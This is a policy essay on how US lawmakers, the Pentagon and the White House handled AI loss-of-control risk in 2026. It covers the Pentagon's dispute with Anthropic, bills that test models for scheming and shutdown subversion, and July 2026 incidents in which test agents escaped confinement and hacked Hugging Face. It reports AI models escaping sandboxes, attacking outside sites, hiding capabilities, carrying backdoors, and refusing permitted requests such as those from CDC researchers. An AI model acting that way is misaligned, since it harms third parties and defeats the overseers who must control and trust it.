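Dev Basumallik, Alex Jumper and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI thought the committee could push the Pentagon to plan for AGI or could become a box-checking exercise. In *The NDAA* (2026), they pointed out that Congress gave it no staff or budget, and that its busy members may send subordinates. As of 30 June 2026, they had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met, though the law doesn't require an announcement. The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish its unclassified part. The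 committee expires at the end of that year.

On 3 March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask for a staff briefing within 60 days. The letter, in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), suggests six subjects for the committee. Banks wanted to know how far China's laboratories had got, how they handled security, and whether America could detect a secret Chinese project or protect its own from sabotage. He asked whether AI might start improving itself rapidly and whether that would give one side a lasting lead, but not whether either side could control it. He also wanted to know how Chinese scientists and policymakers see the risks of AGI, and how similar their views are to those of their American counterparts.

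Elsewhere in the act, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a common way of assessing the AI models it uses. The framework is due in June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems in January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues observe that the definition of a major system excludes anything with fewer than 500 users a year and anything still in research. A very powerful new model that a few dozen specialists are trying out would fit both exceptions.

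### Two ways to write a law

Senators had tried to regulate the most powerful models before that. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans, published a framework with Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, for what they called extreme AI risks, meaning biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would have to know their customers, and developers would need a licence to release a frontier model, with stricter limits on riskier ones. In December the four and Maggie Hassan, a fifth senator, turned the framework into a bill with a title that would appeal to hawks, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The bill expired when that Congress ended weeks later, and Romney retired.

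The four risks are all things people might do with AI, so a model that would never help a terrorist but would resist shutdown could have got a licence.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal addressed that danger directly. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is plainly a hawk on AI, and in January 2025 he proposed cutting American AI off from China's. That September he and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Its broad definition of loss of control includes an AI system that pursues goals its designers didn't intend or subverts a shutdown mechanism. It separately defines "scheming" as a system deceiving its operators, for example by hiding what it can do.

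The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Within 90 days of passage, the Energy Department would have to start a programme of classified tests in which testers as skilled as real attackers would try to break each model's safeguards. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who refused, or who released a model without complying, would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules to Congress, and would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Torres had spoken of superintelligence as the prize, while Hawley and Blumenthal defined it partly by its potential to modify itself in ways that could get around human control.

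Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a bad test result would not stop a release. A developer that joined the programme and supplied what the department asked for could release a model that had schemed in every test. The department would only give the company a report and recommend precautions. It would be testing for disobedience, but could not block a model over it until Congress passed a second law. The Romney group's licence could have blocked a model, but only over misuse.

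The threshold could also become outdated. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After two years, a developer could match a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations using about a ninth as many, and stay outside the programme. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

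Hawley's reasons for the bill were mostly domestic. In the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), he complained that AI's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported", and the announcement listed national security beside civil liberties and jobs. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day he introduced it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025), in a copy from June 2026, shows no action after that. Hawley turned to investigating OpenAI that September.

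Bills to keep chips from China had more support. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, members of both parties pressed for tighter export controls, and several promoted bills such as the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). The article mentions no questions about losing control of American AI.

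### Machines that won't stop and machines that won't shoot

House members spoke more freely in April 2026, when a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Anthropic had recently limited access to its Mythos model because the model was skilled at hacking, and AP reported that many members worried openly about it.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, accepted that AI was "not going anywhere", then asked whether anyone on the panel believed that in this race "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank that generally favours the industry, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously because people need to know much more about how the models work. Beall was also on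 the panel and, according to AP's short account, warned that Congress risked the country's competitive edge if it failed to act on national security. That is the hawkish half of his case, and he may well have given the other half too.

John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared the opposite, that an AI system might keep American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral.

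To a commander in a firefight, a weapon that refuses a lawful order is broken, whatever the reason. It fails the "always" half of the nuclear rule. It may not be misaligned, though, because its developer might have trained it to refuse such orders, in which case the Pentagon's dispute is with the developer. The refusal might also come from a rule that the model learned by accident and applies where nobody intended, and then McGuire's problem and Crane's have the same cause. A general who trained the model to carry out every order would satisfy McGuire, but he would lose a safeguard against criminal orders and still not know whether the model shared his aims.

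## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract let the Pentagon use the technology for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, whose Claude models the American military had used since 2024, would not agree to this. By April, when John McGuire worried aloud that an AI system might refuse to take lethal action, the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic over a similar fear.

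### "Speed wins"

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defence Department, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. He called military AI a race, told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and started seven projects:

- Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI
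- Agent Network, which develops AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it)
- Ender's Foundry, for faster AI simulations of combat
- Open Arsenal, for turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years"
- Project Grant, on deterrence, which the memorandum explains only as "dynamic pressure with interpretable results"
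- GenAI.mil, which gives commercial AI models to the department's three million staff
- Enterprise Agents, for office work

Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration. Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and told buyers to make this a main criterion in choosing suppliers. Jack Clark had described to the House China committee a month-long check for a hidden trigger in a model. That check would take up all 30 days unless the department got the model before its release or trusted the maker to have checked.

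Hegseth ordered his chief AI officer to measure how fast the projects deployed AI, how much people used it, how it affected missions and how "objective" the models were. He didn't ask how often systems failed or did something nobody had ordered, though a bad enough failure would presumably show up as an effect on a mission. Military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI would have their funding reviewed, which gave officers a budget reason to use even systems they doubted.

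### What happened to the rules

The memorandum lets a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Unlike the 2024 framework, which was still in force, the memorandum doesn't require written reasons for a waiver.

Hegseth included testing in a list of things the board might deal with. He wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation", which implies that testing itself inhibits experimentation, although "blockers" to testing could otherwise mean obstacles in the testers' way. He also told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

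He didn't abolish testing, and he couldn't have abolished all of it, because Congress requires realistic operational tests of major weapons before full production and the board cannot waive a statute. But much AI software falls outside that law, and the department's own policies mostly determine how that software is tested.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last reissued in 2023, is one of those policies. It allows weapons that choose their own targets, but it requires senior officials to review many of them before development and again before use, and it requires tests in realistic conditions. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Hegseth's January memorandum neither names nor cancels the directive, but he told his chief AI officer to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. In June, Trump ordered a revised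 version of the directive by 3 September.

The memorandum also makes no mention of the steering committee on advanced AI that Congress had ordered three weeks earlier.

### "Imperfect alignment"

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and that the department must accept this. He didn't define alignment. Most readers would take the sentence to be about AI, because it comes in a paragraph about how fast to adopt it. "Imperfect alignment" could then refer to a model that makes mistakes, refuses orders, or has aims of its own. He might conceivably have meant incomplete agreement between offices, since elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" for policies that agree with each other.

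His claim is often reasonable when the risk is that a model will make mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a base's present software misses 10 of every 100 attacking drones and a new model misses 6. If 100 drones attack each month, delaying the new model by three months for extra testing will let 12 more drones through. Suppose the testing would catch a fault that would otherwise lead the new model to shoot down one friendly aircraft. A commander can weigh the one aircraft against the 12 drones and may well decide not to wait.

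Hegseth would not accept any risk of refusal. His memorandum required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He also barred "ideological 'tuning'" that keeps a model from answering truthfully.

The comparison of risks doesn't work for a model with aims of its own. Nobody can say how many lives would be lost, because nobody knows what its aims would be or how likely such a model is to exist, and more testing time is one of the few things that might help them find out. Hegseth was probably thinking of models that make mistakes. He wrote that models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day", which is a reason to want the latest one if its only faults are mistakes. But a smarter model is harder to check if its faults might include deception.

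### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out much of the dispute's history in facts that neither side contested. The Pentagon had used a special version of Claude, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Its counterintelligence agency had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had never called these terms a security risk.

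In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

In January, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. Media reports that Anthropic later submitted to a court identified this as an operation the two sides had quarrelled over, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael said an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The court record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or objected to the operation itself. Amodei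 told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. (The US–China commission had wanted to use the same law to speed up AGI.) The two threats imply opposite views of Claude, as too dangerous to have and as too important to do without.

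Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then ordered the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors to do business with the company. He formalized the label on 3 March under two laws. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

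The talks still failed, but the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran. According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), Central Command ran it through Maven, a Palantir targeting and planning system.

### Who decides what Claude may do

The department argues that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, decide how America fights. AFPI, a think tank close to Trump, described the problem as a company embedding itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The department also objects on practical grounds to needing a supplier's permission during a battle. Michael said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two limits, but that the department would have had to call the company in real time to get one.

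Amodei argued that Anthropic, as Claude's developer, knew what the model could not do. He wrote to Michael that the limits on its use were based on "how these particular models behave", not on a judgement of how the department ran its operations. He said Claude could not yet be relied on to choose human targets, given the consequences of a mistake. He also said that it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

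The reliability argument is stronger than the surveillance argument. Tests could settle it, and it will no longer hold if the models improve enough. Under its directive on autonomous weapons, the department already reviews whether such a weapon works in realistic conditions, so if Amodei was right, a weapon run by Claude should have failed that review. The surveillance argument is mostly about what a government ought to do with a tool that works. The department can fairly reply that Congress should change the law if the public wants it changed.

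The word "lawful" gives less protection than it seems to, because Congress has not banned autonomous weapons and the main limit on them is a directive that the department can rewrite. A company that accepts "any lawful use" also accepts whatever the directive later permits. Someone who trusts the department's reviews and tests has little reason to want the maker's limits as well, but the January memorandum made that trust harder to justify by providing for a board that can waive requirements.

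The department had said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so its hard fight over the terms is odd. If it did not, the terms did not restrict anything it planned to do at the time, and the dispute was over who would decide later on. Michael has since described wider restrictions. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to RedState's account of the case, however, Anthropic allows weapons development.

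### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in Washington on 9 March, because Hegseth had used two laws that are challenged in different courts. Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. Michael wrote that Claude was "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a war.

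The evidence was against this. Anthropic hands over a finished model and then cannot see, change or switch off the copy the military runs. To update it, the company has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test on realistic tasks before approving. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic, which violates the First Amendment.

In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the label during "an active military conflict". On 25 September it upheld the label, 2–1. The law in this case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a system, whereas the law in the San Francisco case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage one. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant sabotage and malicious code. Judge Gregory Katsas replied that a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is deliberately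 manipulating how the model works, which made manipulation a "certainty". He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that it also made no difference that Anthropic couldn't reach the model after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read this law, too, as requiring malice.

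Katsas's reasoning would cover nearly every AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. It also seems to cover alignment training, which changes how a model behaves so that it does what people intend.

Not all hawks backed the department. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and from a group that included Dean Ball, who had worked on Trump's AI Action Plan. AFPI says it filed the only brief supporting the government before the September ruling.

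By late November 2026, Anthropic had lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain but not in the rest of the government. Lin's ruling still protected it from the wider ban. On 13 October it had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely. The day after the company went public at a value of almost $2 trillion, Michael was still calling it a supply chain risk. Other agencies had meanwhile started using Anthropic's newer Mythos model, including the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon.

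### A model that obeys its maker

In his post of 27 February, Trump called Anthropic an "out-of-control" company. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. They feared that Claude would obey its developer when a commander needed it to obey him. This is a real control problem, but it concerns whom an AI system obeys, whereas alignment researchers' worst case is a system that does what nobody wants.

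Michael's memo comes close to describing that worst case. He worried about "hidden biases or backdoors", and about a model that behaves differently in wartime than it did before. Without the words "controlled by a hostile party", the description could be an alignment researcher's warning about any frontier model. The government in effect agreed, conceding to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Its remaining objection was that it distrusted Anthropic. On the day Hegseth announced the label, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. OpenAI's models were just as opaque, so switching suppliers did nothing to address the risk of hidden aims.

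An unintended refusal is a form of misalignment. The court record has one clear example. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), apparently because a safeguard meant for the public also blocked disease researchers. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice. The D.C. Circuit took the refusals as evidence that Claude might fail the military too, and Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

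He was worried about the "always" half of the old nuclear rule that a weapon must always work when ordered and never otherwise. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was meant to serve the "never" half by keeping an unreliable machine from killing the wrong people. Neither side's remedy covers every way a model can fail its operators.

| What is wrong with the model | "Any lawful use" contract | Another supplier | More testing |
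|---|---|---|---|
| It makes mistakes | No help | Helps if the other model is better | Finds many of them |
| Its maker trained it to refuse | Helps if the maker retrains it | Helps if the other maker doesn't | Finds the refusals |
| It learned a refusal that nobody intended | No help by itself | May help | Finds some of them |
| It hides aims of its own | No help | No reason to expect help | May miss them |

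The contract clause binds the company but does not change the model. Anthropic's two limits were also only contract terms, which the company had no technical means of enforcing, so signing would not have changed how Claude behaved. The department put its effort into contracts and suppliers while its strategy reduced the time for testing.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Hegseth's February post had mocked Anthropic's "defective altruism", a reference to effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and its donors have paid for much of the research on AI catastrophes. In September, Amodei and other AI executives called for a slower pace of development. The department then posted a graphic on X promoting "AI-First" and "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides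 as AI fears spread*. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that several senior figures in the administration also attacked the movement that week.

The slogan turns a question about machines into one about loyalty. An officer who thinks a model might deceive its operators now has to say so knowing that his department has linked such worries to a foreign-sounding creed. Voicing the worry can also count against a company. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI in November in support of the Pentagon. A company that says its technology threatens the world gives the government a reason to want authority over the company, but that authority would not make the technology follow instructions.

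In Lin's account, Hegseth came closest to agreeing with Anthropic in the February meeting, when he called worries about surveillance and autonomous weapons "understandable". Those worries are narrower than loss of control. In September the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, called AI a race the United States cannot lose. Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, citing Politico, reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that a runaway AI that breaks into systems and damages them threatens the Pentagon as much as any other organisation. He thought the Pentagon was very good at assessing risks but had so far declined to assess this one.

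## After the agent break-ins of July 2026: how hawks answered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their confined environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. OpenAI had not ordered the attack. Kokotajlo estimated that the "Swarm", as the agents called themselves, had about a thousand members. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had hacked outside sites during tests. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, both companies paused training of their new models and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards.

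Most politicians did not respond until September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, quit the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The hawks were therefore responding both to the break-ins and to three rich men who wanted something from Washington, and several attacked the men.

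### Three Republican senators

Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in early September over the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported. His position had to shift less than those of most hawks, since his 2025 bill with Richard Blumenthal already provided for testing whether models escape human control. On 30 September he chaired a hearing of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, where Kokotajlo testified.

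Kokotajlo told the senators that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. He gave a 50% chance that it would do the whole research process by the end of 2028. He said the companies would then have swarms of hundreds of thousands of agents, hundreds of times larger than the one in July. People would be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on the staff to explain what it was doing. The race he described was between two American companies, so hawks could not end it by beating China.

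Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Commerce Committee, where Hawley's bill had stalled. He wanted a law on catastrophic risks, but that same month he said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots", as CBS News reported. That preference makes sense only if the robots obey their owners. The agents in the July break-ins were American, and they attacked a company headquartered in New York.

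The Los Angeles Times reported on 14 September that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with Democrats on a bill against AI's worst dangers, including its use to develop biological weapons. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* described what seems to be the same effort, a bipartisan bill that would make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them. Nobody had published the bill's text. Using AI to develop a biological weapon is misuse, but a duty to report dangers could also cover a model that attacks someone unasked, depending on the bill's definitions.

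Thune's support mattered more than Hawley's because, as majority leader, he largely decides what the Senate votes on. But Congress had not passed such a law by early December, and members were still demanding one as urgently as they had in September.

### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told CNN on 13 September that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". According to the Los Angeles Times, he also said Congress could not impose a moratorium because China would overtake America, and that it had to "simultaneously" protect innovation and make sure models were safe.

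Johnson's argument works better against a moratorium than against the bills before him. Requiring companies to test models and report the results would slow them a little but not stop them. A House bill from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would put independent government auditors inside AI laboratories and create a federal "kill switch" to shut down agents in an emergency. Neither measure would require anyone to stop training. The newspaper doubted that Johnson would let such a bill reach the floor.

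Johnson instead proposed that Congress meet with the heads of the AI companies. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. The House had only four working days left before members went home to campaign, so legislating slowly, as Johnson preferred, meant in practice that nothing would pass before the election.

When asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were bringing up things that would never happen, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece hostile to him. The next day he wrote that AI taking over the world "is a HOAX" and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI.

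In the same posts he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and said his administration had already stopped "AI 'people'" from doing bad things, giving Amodei as an example. The two claims are consistent if AI does only what its makers tell it, because a strong president who controls the makers then controls the AI. The break-ins were evidence that AI can do more than its makers tell it to.

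Vice President Vance called the companies' pleas for regulation a Trojan horse. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the best case for this suspicion. He wrote that companies frightened by their own unreleased models should slow down and stop pretending they needed permission. He accused them of wanting an antitrust exemption to form a cartel, and pointed out that they would face huge lawsuits if a product caused a seriously damaging cyberattack.

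Sacks was right that companies can pause by themselves, because two had just done so. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its closest competitor, which is why the executives wanted to slow down together. His point about lawsuits also supports the opposite side, since a company that fears being sued over a cyberattack presumably thinks its product might carry one out.

### The China committee

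Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House China committee, is not a typical hawk. According to The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with ‘economic patriotism’ agenda to lead Democrats* (2026), he broke with the committee in 2024 by voting against a bill to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app. He also favoured talking to Beijing when few in Congress did, and went there in September 2025.

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump was due to receive Xi Jinping in Washington, Khanna held a virtual hearing on a binding and verifiable agreement with China. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP announced that the hearing would address "shared risks, like loss of control and misalignment". Few politicians in this debate have named the danger so exactly. But Khanna had called the hearing himself, the Republicans who ran the committee had not made it official, and it could not send a bill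 to the House.

All eleven Democrats on the committee wrote to Trump asking him to make AI a central topic of his meeting with Xi. Seventeen Democratic senators asked him to seek common rules with China for testing advanced systems and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). No Republican signed either letter, although Republicans were helping to write the domestic bills. Thune could work on a testing law without trusting Beijing, but a mutual pause requires some trust or very good inspections.

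Khanna had already asked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join the American companies in pacing their work, with a deadline of 22 September. None replied, and a week after the deadline he wrote again. IANS reported that he asked whether they were building AI that could improve itself, when they expected to reach AGI, and whether they tested models on computers cut off from outside networks. He also asked whether they would admit independent inspectors. In the same letters he accused the companies of censorship, of complicity in human rights abuses and of helping China's army. He conceded that full answers were unlikely.

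Khanna's letter to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may prove more useful because Clayton's agencies can be made to reply. Khanna asked them to assess how well the United States could respond if a laboratory lost control of an advanced system, and how Xi and the Communist Party understand catastrophic risks, including misalignment. American politicians have mostly guessed at the second.

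Early in December Khanna held another shadow hearing. IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026) reported that one witness was Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, the institute that wanted red lines drawn at chip factories. Khanna recalled the five principles he had proposed for a treaty:

- a global pause on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself
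- a global pause on AGI, which he defined as AI that exceeds human capabilities
- mandatory kill switches
- mandatory audits
- verification strong enough to hold Beijing to the rules

Khanna said such a treaty "will not happen tomorrow" with Trump in office, so he turned to steps that both countries could take quickly. The first was to protect the internet from AI-driven cyberattacks. He blamed Chinese models that anyone can download, which he said have fewer safeguards, and warned Xi that a collapse would hurt China just as much. He also called losing the AI race a national security "nightmare". His September letters were mainly about machines that nobody controls, but the step he put first in December was mainly about people misusing Chinese models. He may have chosen it because it is an easier subject for a China committee.

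John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, seems to have said little in public about losing control of American AI. In April he complained that Chinese companies were doing everything they could to get American chips, the South China Morning Post reported. The committee's November list of hearings shows one official hearing after the summer recess, on import controls. He may have spoken elsewhere, and the committee exists to watch China, so the list is weak evidence of what he thinks.

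Roger Wicker and Mike Rogers, the Republican chairmen of the Armed Services committees, are also hard to judge. They could respond through the annual defence bill, but the Senate committee wrote its AI provisions before the break-ins. Those provisions concern the Pentagon's systems, whereas the July agents belonged to a company. If the final bill covers models being tested at a company that supplies the Pentagon, that will suggest the break-ins influenced it.

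### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after calling AI takeover a hoax, Trump signed the White House accord on "super intelligence" with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP reported that it covers each company's internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and Trump described it as "morally binding".

The accord deals with loss of control indirectly, since its auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended, which the July agents did not. The part on internal controls is the most relevant to those events, because the agents broke out during testing and a check only before release would have come too late. But OpenAI had internal controls in July too, and its agents got past them, so the accord's effect depends largely on how strict the auditors are and who reads their reports.

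Before the meeting, Khanna dismissed it as an attempt to reassure Americans that the companies would behave, according to Financiarul's *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*, a Romanian account of his interview with The Verge. Johnson was due to attend, so he got roughly the talk with executives he had proposed.

By early December, no public audit had shown whether the accord worked. Alexandr Wang had mentioned that Meta signed it when he warned in November that people could lose control of AI. Clayton's task force on AI had until about early February to report. Separately, three agencies had published their definition of a control incident in October, the most concrete federal document of the autumn.

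### A line to Beijing

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, China's government said the two had agreed to hold talks on AI, but the White House did not confirm this at the time. In Washington in September, they agreed on a dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). American officials call it a dialogue on "superintelligence", which under Trump's renaming means AI of any kind.

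Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the plan on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quoted him as saying the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides would exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". That wording could cover an AI system that disobeys, although Bessent did not use the phrase "loss of control".

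Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises asked for something similar, a private line to Beijing set up before a crisis. It would be meant to keep China from mistaking an escaped American agent for an American attack. But a government can only warn about what it knows. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. For a week, nobody could have told Beijing whose agents they were. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July concerned tests going back to April.

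The warning channel also needs a threshold for alerts. An agent that breaks into one American website during a test may not seem worth a call to Beijing. If the same agent reached a Chinese bank, China would want to know at once, but the United States would want to be sure before admitting anything. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

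Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). He also said that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

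If Bessent reported the agreement accurately, it is broader than the promise Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also less definite, because Bessent, speaking on television, did not explain what makes an action "major" or whether a commander who releases a weapon to choose its own targets is "involved". The Pentagon's strategy, which includes agents for "kill chain execution", may or may not comply with the agreement as he described it. The agreement also does not address agents like those of July, which had escaped from a company's test and were not part of any military decision.

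The rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. On the day of the meeting, Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. There was no public sign yet that the channel was working.

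### What Xi said, and who believed him

Xi warned of a "loss of control" of AI in June 2026. In July he said countries must work together to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The June phrase was ambiguous, but the two later statements are about people controlling the technology itself.

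Khanna thinks Xi's interest is real. "China doesn't want to lose control over AI models either", he told NBC in September, in an interview quoted in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. He thought self-improving AI was an even bigger danger to China because its society is more closed. Two weeks earlier, China's spy chief had warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on the country, which gives Khanna's view some support. But the party would fear a system that obeyed Chinese dissidents as well as one that obeyed nobody, and Washington shares only the second fear. A closed society may also be better at cutting off its own networks in an emergency.

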